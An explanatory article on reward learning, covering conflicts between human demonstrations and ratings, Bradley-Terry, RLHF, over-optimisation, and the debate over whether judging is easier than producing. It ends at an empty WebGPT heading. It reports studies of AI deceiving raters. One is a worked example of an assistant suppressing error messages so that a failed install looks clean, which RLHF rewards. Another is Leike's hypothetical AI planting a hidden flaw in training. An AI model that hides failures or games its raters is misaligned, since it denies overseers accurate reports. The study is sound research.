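# When Judging Is Easier Than Producing: Conflicts Between Demonstrations and Ratings in Reward Learning

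## Learning a reward from examples and from comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer from human behaviour what people want a system to do. It produces a reward, a numerical score for how good an output is, which a training procedure then tries to raise. Engineers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a fair summary, although most people can write or recognise a good example. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the human data comes mainly in two forms. A demonstration is an output that a person (the demonstrator) wrote to show the model what a good answer looks like. A comparison is a record that a rater preferred one output to another for the same prompt. The rater may be a person or a model standing in for one.

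Developers often use examples and comparisons one after the other, assuming that both reflect the same wishes, but sometimes they do not. People may mostly write one kind of answer but choose another kind when they see the two side by side. The examples and comparisons then imply opposite rewards, and whoever trains the model has to decide, knowingly or not, which to use.

### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

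In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired choices that most reward learning still uses. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge picks item x over item y is p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), turns this into

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. With equal scores the rater is tossing a coin. A lead of 1 gives x about 73 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. The formula also runs backwards: the reward gap between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(votes for x / votes for y). Only gaps have any meaning, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, since adding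 the same constant to every score changes no probability.

Developers cannot collect votes on every possible answer, so they train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward of new outputs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Training minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only the better of the answers offered, and all of them may be wrong.

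In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most common objective as the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a fixed reference model.

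### Demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning and the reward behind them

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler. Trainers give the model a prompt and the demonstrator's answer, then adjust the model to make that answer more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. RLHF normally starts from a model already trained this way. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classifies supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. Its known weakness is that one mistake puts the model in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely, and the classical bound on expected errors grows with the square of the output's length.

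No reward appears anywhere in that recipe. To extract one, a learner needs a theory of how people come to write what they write, and inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of rewards from behaviour, supplies a simple one. People usually produce what they value most, but not always, and the better an answer is the likelier they are to write it:

P(a person writes x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x′)),

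where the sum runs over every answer x′ that the person could have written. The probability of writing x is then proportional to exp(r(x)), and the reward gap between two answers is again a logarithm of odds, this time the odds of one turning up among the demonstrations rather than the other.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that the objective of supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards from behaviour. A model trained only to imitate therefore already has an implicit reward for every token. They recovered that reward and trained the model further on it, and the result beat the purely imitating model on instruction-following benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to demonstrations alone, alternating between improving the language model against the current reward and revising the reward so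 that the best policy under it makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. On held-out preference data, the learned reward could tell better answers from worse. Demonstrations and comparisons therefore often favour the same answers, so the cases where they conflict need explaining.

### When one reward should explain both

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts the two formulas into a single framework. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where a person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β·r(c)) and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. The two kinds of data differ in the set of options: a rater chooses between two outputs shown on a screen, while a demonstrator chooses from everything he or she could have written. Nobody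 has a list of everything a demonstrator could have written, so the learner has to assume a set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that "we may get it wrong".

Another identity, noted in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), makes a conflict easy to define. If P(x) is the probability of producing x under the exp(r) rule, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing x over y is σ(ln P(x) − ln P(y)). So if the same reward and the same β govern both writing and choosing, people who write x nineteen times for every y should also choose x over y nineteen times out of twenty.

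Allowing writers and raters different values of β loosens the prediction, because raters may be noisier or steadier than writers. But if both values are positive, the two percentages must still fall on the same side of 50%, since random error can weaken a preference but not reverse it. So when writers clearly favour one answer and raters clearly favour the other, at least one of the two formulas is systematically wrong about the people it describes.

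### Over-optimisation

Training optimises against the reward constantly, which makes errors in it more harmful. Pushing too hard usually leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect using a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the top scorer, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b),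 and further optimisation lowers the gold score.

Over-optimisation can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which uses GPT-4 as the judge, reports it in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. The paper also finds that lower-capacity models rely more on simple features such as length.

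More data increases the attainable gain, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4, provided K is not the limiting term. The curve closely fits the results of their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, although a plain log M fits about as well for the smallest reward model they tried.

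The experiments with a gold reward model treat that model as right by definition, so they measure how far a learned reward strays from its raters, not how far the raters stray from ground truth. Ground truth here means a standard of quality that does not depend on the ratings, such as a test suite or a known correct answer. Extra comparisons do not reduce the raters' own error. If raters share a bias, more votes from them only give a more precise estimate of the biased reward.

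### Two explanations of a conflict

One explanation is the generation–evaluation asymmetry, the claim that judging an output takes less skill or effort than producing it, so people can recognise better work than they can produce. Lambert calls telling a good answer from a bad one "far easier" than writing a good one, and gives this as a core intuition for why comparison data works so well. Sun and van der Schaar say that annotators are often more capable when choosing between two responses than when writing a full one, and that asking for ideal responses at scale is expensive and mentally taxing. Something similar may be true of the networks themselves. Swamy and colleagues examined possible reasons why training through a reward model succeeds, and the best supported was that on many problems a model that judges outputs is simpler to learn than one that produces them. On this account, demonstrations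 and comparisons conflict because demonstrations are limited by the demonstrators' skill, while comparisons can favour work beyond it, so the developer should follow the comparisons.

The other explanation is that the raters are at fault. A person who writes an answer has to work it out, but a person who picks between two answers can choose without doing so and may rely on surface cues. These are features such as length, formatting, confident tone or fashionable wording that can win a rating without making the output better. A careful writer has no reason to add them and some reason to leave them out. Despite the confidence in comparisons quoted above, Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful among the standard failures of RLHF, and attributes some flattery of users to preference data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive or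 sure. On this account, the demonstrations are more reliable. The comparisons reflect an added taste that the same people would reject if they checked the facts, and a developer who follows the comparisons will train that taste into the model.

### Two prompts with the same counts

The data can do little to settle this, as an invented example shows. There are two prompts, each with two candidate answers, and each answer is one fixed text. Prompt 1 has a plain correct answer and a superb correct answer that few demonstrators could write. Prompt 2 has a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. Each prompt goes to a hundred demonstrators and a hundred raters.

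| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | correct | correct |
| Other answer | correct and superb | polished and wrong |
| Demonstrations, plain : other | 95 : 5 | 95 : 5 |
| Raters' choices, plain : other | 25 : 75 | 25 : 75 |
| Plain answer's lead, from demonstrations | ln 19 ≈ +2.94 | ln 19 ≈ +2.94 |
| Plain answer's lead, from comparisons | −ln 3 ≈ −1.10 | −ln 3 ≈ −1.10 |
| Better answer by ground truth | other | plain |

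The two estimates lie ln 57 ≈ 4.04 apart, on opposite sides of zero, and with a hundred observations behind each, chance is not a plausible explanation. The counts are identical for both prompts, but the raters are right on the first and wrong on the second. Any rule that uses only the counts must therefore favor the same answer on both prompts and be wrong on one of them. This includes rules that train on both signals jointly. For example, pooling all two hundred observations with equal weight gives the plain answer a lead of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 on both prompts, which is wrong on the first.

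Under each explanation, one formula is wrong and can be corrected. For Prompt 1, suppose only five of the hundred demonstrators could write the superb answer, and all five did. The other ninety-five could write only the other answer. The exp(r) rule gives a lone option a probability of 1 whatever its reward, so their demonstrations provide no evidence about which answer is better. The five who could write either answer all chose the one most raters preferred, so the demonstrations no longer conflict with the ratings.

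Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a learner misses this and assumes people had options they didn't have. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, fuller bag. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also ran simulations in which a robot learned from demonstrated routes in small grid worlds. The median loss from such mistakes was zero, since the robot often ended up with the same plan anyway. Some losses were very large, though, and in the most extreme case the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

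For Prompt 2, the repair is to add a bonus for polish to the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters fully register that the polished answer is wrong, the bonus must be the full 4.04 for that answer to get 75 votes. With a bonus that large, a polished answer would win 57 of 58 contests against an equally good unpolished one, which is hard to believe. If raters miss the error and think both answers are correct, a bonus of 1.10 is enough. The second explanation is therefore most plausible where mistakes are hard to spot.

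The same counts could equally support applying these repairs the wrong way round, by concluding that only five demonstrators were gifted enough to write the polished wrong answer, or that raters fell for the superb answer's style. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process, errors included, by which a person turns wishes into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which reward is right, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite, and the two descriptions are about equally long. More observations would not help, because the argument already assumes that the learner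 knows the behaviour perfectly. The learner needs an assumption about where people go wrong, and it has to come from outside the record of their choices, for instance from knowing whether the demonstrators could have written the other answer or whether the raters had any means of checking it.

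## What theory says about judging and producing

People often assume that judging is easier than producing. The usual argument for this starts from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### The argument from computational complexity

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map once and uses only existing roads. If the map has twenty towns, anyone can check a proposed route by confirming that no town is missing or repeated and that all twenty roads exist. Finding such a route is harder. There are 19!/2 possible round trips, about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer testing a billion a second would need almost two years to go through them. Cleverer methods handle twenty towns quickly, but every known method's worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of towns, while the time needed to check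 a route grows far more slowly.

Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proof that the answer is yes, such as a route through the towns. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, which would mean that some problems have proofs that are quick to check but no quick method of solution. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in mathematics.

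Anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap between the two skills is therefore the amount of search required. Generating n answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest is a search of this type, but a reward model is not an exact test. It can judge the quality of a story or a piece of advice only approximately, so selecting with it raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good answer. The argument from P and NP assumes an exact checker and gives no reason to trust an approximate one.

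### Leike's everyday cases

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, not just formal problems. He hoped AI systems would produce most alignment research, the work of making such systems do what people intend, while humans judged it. This plan saves effort only if judging the research takes less work than doing it.

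Several of Leike's cases come from ordinary life. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is winning and only a few people can play that well. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers assess staff in a small fraction of the time they spend working, and if those assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them would do better. Leike also gives a case where buyers judge badly. Checking a nutritional supplement takes laboratory equipment, so most customers can't reliably tell what they are buying, and the market fills with products that don't match their labels.

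Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that has tested its reviewing by having two committees judge the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, or four reviews of three hours each. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, with 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. He calls this much higher than the 70 to 80% agreement among people who labelled data for OpenAI, but the 77% falls within that range.

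The 77% agreement is less impressive when compared with chance, a figure Leike does not give. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). With 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, they disagree on 23% of papers, half in each direction, so each committee rejects nearly half of the papers the other accepts (11.5 of every 25). Twelve hours of reviewing therefore picks up real differences between papers, but leaves nearly half of the acceptances in doubt. Two committees with the same taste would also agree when both were wrong. Leike accordingly limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

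Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is genuine. Encrypting or hashing a picture of a dog (scrambling it into data that looks random) is easy, but telling whether some data came from one is very hard, and cryptography depends on that. Inputs built to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Leike imagines a malicious AI system that plants a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. When code is too dangerous to run, he doubts that reviewing it is easier than writing it, and suggests that rewriting it from scratch might take less work than finding a hidden flaw.

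### Wentworth's halting programs and Christiano's answers

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces the intuition that checking is easier than producing to P versus NP. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he argues that P versus NP shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His example of a problem outside that class is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a word and stop, but no program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

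This example works because the writer can pick a simple answer from infinitely many correct ones, while the checker has to handle any answer submitted. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the same point more generally. If a question has exactly one correct answer, producing is at least as hard as checking, because someone who can produce the answer can check any other by comparing the two. As the number of correct answers grows, producing gets easier and can become easier than checking. The paper compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be difficult to trace. The open-ended prompts common in chatbot training usually have many acceptable answers.

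Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied in the comments that a person who asks for something can reject what they receive. He compared Wentworth's task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a twelve-inch pile, and judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one that baffles them. Christiano also argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. An AI system could therefore look for the holes, and people would only have to check what it found.

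Wentworth thought that sending work back would fail against an adversary. A judge can recognize a borderline pile of sand as borderline, but an adversary looks for cases that fool the judge completely, so the judge sees no reason to send them back. He also thought everyday experience was a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work that is easy to check. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would think themselves competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

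They also disagreed about what the lack of known counterexamples shows. Wentworth took it as very weak evidence, because he expected that people would mostly not notice flaws they cannot recognise even when someone points them out. Christiano suggested looking at cases where ground truth is available, such as computer security, where anyone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in, even if the listener cannot follow the explanation. He had looked at some entries from a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once it was pointed out.

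Christiano's remedies are reasonable, but ordinary comparison data are collected without them. Raters who can't check either answer usually have to pick one anyway, and nobody points out mistakes to them. But Wentworth's adversary is partly present in every training run. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so if some wrong answers reliably win ratings, training will tend to produce them, even without any intent to deceive. A developer who wants to rely on Christiano's argument has to build his remedies into the process, for instance by letting raters reject both answers and showing them criticisms to check.

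### Easier than producing is not the same as easy

Some of this disagreement comes from treating the claim that checking is easier than producing as if it meant that checking is easy. Suppose a proof takes an expert 1,000 hours to find and 50 hours to check. Checking is twenty times easier, but a rater with ten minutes can do neither, so the rating is worthless. Wentworth's remark about the death sentence and Christiano's about a meaningful chance of detection are consistent once the standard is explicit, because reviewers can catch many errors with little effort and still have no practical way to catch all of them.

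*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* includes a proof that picking the correct answer from a list is strictly easier than verifying an answer by itself. With two options, someone who spots an error in one can choose the other without knowing why it is right. This is a reason to collect comparisons, since a rater needs less skill to make a useful choice than to certify an answer. But a correct choice is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and a rater who chose well between a right and a wrong answer may struggle when both are wrong.

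The asymmetry is also a claim about two skills of the same person, whereas a rater in RLHF judges the work of a model that may be more capable than the rater. Imagine that someone can write answers up to level 5 on a difficulty scale and judge answers up to level 7. Their comparisons could train a model to write at level 7, which is beyond what they could demonstrate. At level 9, they can no longer reliably tell sound work from work that only looks sound, even though they judge better than they write. Leike limits his claim in this way, giving humans with AI assistance an advantage over "similarly smart AI generators". He expects the approach to work for long enough to be useful, not indefinitely.

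Even within a single language model, the size of the gap between judging and producing depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that one group found no gap when the model Qwen-2 answered factual questions from a standard test set, and that another documented tasks on which models produced better than they judged. The gap could plausibly disappear for factual questions because checking an answer takes the same knowledge as supplying it. A model that does not know when a treaty was signed gains little from seeing a proposed date. The same is true of a human rater without a reference book.

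### When checking is easy

A more practical approach is to ask which tasks are easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei describes how widely tasks vary in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking someone else's sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose it in a sentence.

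Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches real quality, and many solutions to one problem can be ranked by quality. A mathematics problem with an answer key meets most of these conditions, but it is less certain that a choice between two long replies does.

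| Wei's condition | Mathematics problem with an answer key | Rater choosing between two long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Often partial |
| Check takes seconds | Yes | A choice can, but checking the facts usually cannot |
| Many checks at once | Yes | With more raters, or a model as rater |
| Result follows real quality | Yes, for the final answer | Only as far as the rater can tell |
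| Solutions ranked by degree | No, each is right or wrong | Yes, once a reward model turns choices into scores |

A reward model can make the right-hand column look better than it is. It scores any number of answers on a continuous scale, each in a fraction of a second, so three of the five conditions hold almost automatically. The other two depend on the raters. If they disagree on what is good, or cannot recognize it, training will efficiently produce whatever they happened to choose.

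Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. Once someone has done the hard work of writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each later check takes little effort. In reward learning, developers can therefore partly control how much easier judging is than producing. For example, a rater who struggles to find a mistake by reading a program may find it easily with the test results on the same screen.

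### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Swamy and colleagues ask why training a language model through a reward model works better than training it directly on comparisons. In theory, it should not. The comparisons are the only human input, and the reward model is trained on them, so its scores for new answers contain no new human judgement. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot make them more informative about their source. Training a reward model first can therefore lose information but not add any.

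Under ideal conditions, the extra step changes nothing at all. Direct training looks for the policy π (a model viewed as a producer of answers) that minimises the average of

−ln σ(ln π(chosen) − ln π(rejected)).

Reward training minimises the same expression with r in place of ln π.

If the rewards that the second method can represent are exactly the functions ln π available to the first, the two methods solve the same problem, with solution r = ln π. RLHF then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping the answers varied. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which equals π, so it is the same policy that direct training produces.

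A case with two possible answers and votes split 75 to 25 illustrates this. Direct training gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.75. Reward training gives it a reward ln 3 higher than the other answer's. Making each probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward, then gives odds of 3 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.75. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result when a penalty for moving away from a reference model replaces the entropy bonus. RLHF then gives the same result as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The proofs assume perfect optimisation and networks that can represent the solutions.

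Real training runs do not behave this way. The researchers trained Pythia models, an open family of language models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, with GPT-4o judging the results in place of people. Both routes used DPO, with the same starting model and settings. Direct training used the human comparisons. For the indirect route, the researchers trained a reward model on those same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. The indirect route won by 10 to 12 percentage points across the amounts of comparison data they tested. It also improved models that had already been trained directly, without additional human data.

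They first looked for ordinary explanations of the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that the extra machine-labelled pairs simply make learning easier. The advantage also remained when all the training pairs came from a single model, so widely varied data was not essential. However, reward models that score a whole answer at once predicted held-out preferences better than rewards built by adding up a language model's token probabilities, even though both started from the same network and used the same data.

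Their preferred explanation is that judging can be simpler to learn than producing. In a maze, for example, a reward model needs to learn only that reaching the exit without walking through walls is good, which may take only a few examples, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so training may find the simple reward but not the complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then works out the policy from the reward, which takes computation but no further human data. In effect, learning a reward first limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while training a policy directly searches among all policies.

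When used to pick the best of several summaries, reward models much smaller than the summariser gave nearly the same results as ones of equal size, and larger ones brought no noticeable improvement. The researchers take this as evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The result is suggestive, but noise in the preference data could also have limited both large and small reward models.

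A more direct test is to remove the gap in difficulty between judging and writing and see whether the advantage disappears. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, which left little for a policy to plan, and the indirect route gained only about 1%. In another, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order, and the advantage vanished. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary for each post, and a model that knows it can copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing. Both results fit the explanation, although they come from one task and fairly small models.

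Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They studied the rewards that DPO builds from a language model's own probabilities, which often rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model. They proved that a model can learn to judge answers this way without learning to write good ones, so having to learn to write does not explain the lower accuracy. The reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since training began. A model can therefore separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ while raising the probability of a correct answer by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, a correct answer that started at one in a billion has to rise only to about three in a billion at most, so the model would still almost never write it.

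Razin and colleagues confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips described above. A model with 1 billion parameters learned to tell valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it never generated a valid cycle. They attribute the usual inaccuracy of DPO's rewards to a dependence on exact wording. After training on answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, these rewards ranked paraphrases of the same answers correctly only about 2% of the time, while separate reward models made no mistakes. This gives another reason why whole-answer reward models rank better, which weakens their higher accuracy as evidence for the simplicity explanation. However, dependence on wording does not explain why their advantage disappeared with two-word summaries.

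Whichever account is right, it concerns what networks can learn from comparisons and doesn't show that the people who made the comparisons judged correctly. A preference for longer answers is about as simple as a reward can be, so a network would learn it easily. If raters have that preference, the mechanism that makes reward models effective will also make them effective at passing it on.

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

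Judging can fail even when the rater has all the skill the task requires. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model did, such as a log file but not the commands behind it. The rater forms beliefs about what probably happened, uses them to calculate each record's expected value, and prefers the record with the higher value, with the same random error as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks to them.

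Their main example is an assistant installing graphics software on a computer. It first installs the drivers, worth 1 point, and can then stop or try to install a package called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that suppresses error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts another point because the user dislikes being left uninformed. A successful installation shows up in the log either way, while a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

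Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a rater who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped or hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater values the silent log at −2. An honest record of failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly. Averaging over success and failure gives these values.

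| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last option, although honest logging is better. Comparing the two failures directly, a rater with β = 1 would choose the hidden one 88% of the time, but only 27% of the time if they knew what had happened. Hiding errors raises the policy's score as long as a silent log looks better to raters than a recorded failure, which here holds until they are more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that a silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy scores higher than the best policy because it makes raters overestimate it by more.

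The example also produces a conflict between demonstrations and ratings. Lang and colleagues do not model demonstrators, but it is easy to add one who has the same values and knows which commands ran. Under the exp(r) rule, that person would choose honest logging over hidden errors about 62% of the time, because honest logging is worth half a point more. The raters' comparisons, however, favour hiding errors by a full point. This conflict can arise even if the demonstrator is no more skilled than the rater, because the demonstrator is better informed.

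Making raters more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and raters are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but raters value it at −4.4. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and raters value it correctly, so RLHF favors an attempt that will probably fail over one that raters would suspect of hiding a failure. The researchers call this overjustification, giving up real value so that raters underestimate the work less. In another of their examples, an assistant trained by distrustful raters produces long, detailed logs that the raters would rather not read. With trusting raters, it skips the optional part of the job because they assume it was done.

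They prove that, in their model, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees and RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real raters. It assumes simplified people who have definite beliefs and calculate averages, and the accompanying experiments used simulated raters on small problems like these. The researchers consider their assumptions generous and expect real difficulties to be at least as bad.

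A developer who knows what raters saw and believed can sometimes correct for it. When Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into the reward learning, the assistant found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. The exception was the CUDA installation that works half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings reveal only an average of the two outcomes' value to the user. More ratings of the same logs would not separate the two values, but showing raters the command the assistant ran would.

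## Experiments that train on examples or on judgements

Three papers that OpenAI researchers published between 2020 and 2022 are a major source of the belief that ratings can make a model better than the people who wrote its examples. In each paper, a model trained on comparisons beat human writing, a model trained only to imitate human writing, or both. Raters' judgements were the main measure of success, so it matters who wrote the examples, who judged, and what each group was trying to do.

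### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary of it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as demonstrations. They kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long and trained models to imitate the summaries. Contractors then made nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to raise the summariser's score from that model, with the usual penalty for drifting from the imitation model.

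Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, raters would prefer the small model's summaries to the large one's about 67% of the time. They preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings to the posters' about 70% of the time. They gave that model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' and 20% for those of an imitation model of the same size.

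Some of this advantage came from length, because the models trained on ratings wrote longer summaries. To control for this, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set the logarithm to zero, which corresponds to summaries of equal length. The larger model's win rate fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over imitation. The reward model also gave more weight to length than people did. When someone improved a summary by making it shorter, human raters chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model chose it only 62.6% of the time.

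The posters and the raters also had different aims, which a correction for length cannot fix. The researchers wanted a summary to serve a reader who could not see the post. The posters had never received that instruction, and their readers could see the whole post. One poster's summary of his request for dating advice mentioned only the beach, his nerves and the question of what to bring. The model's summary added that the couple would cycle there, which helps only a reader who has not seen the post. The 61% win rate therefore reflects this difference in purpose as well as any difference in skill.

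In a clearer case from the same paper, raters scored summaries of a standard collection of news articles. They gave the human summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. Adjusting for length lowered the second score to 5.68, which was still slightly higher. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. This was probably because news sites had written the summaries as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. A program that copies three sentences therefore scored higher than journalists, although this doesn't mean it writes better than they do.

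Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimisation with human raters, two years before Gao and colleagues measured it with a gold model. They trained a series of summarisers against an early version of the reward model, weakening the penalty for drift each time, and had raters compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters liked them less, although the reward model still predicted that raters would prefer them. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. When the summarisers were optimised for ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

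The experiment did not compare demonstrations and ratings that took equal effort to collect. The demonstrations were text the researchers found on a website, whereas the ratings took thousands of hours from contractors they had trained, corrected and, in some cases, dismissed. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to pay people to spend as many hours writing good summaries for the imitation model. They acknowledged this and said it would have cost too much.

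### WebGPT against its own demonstrators

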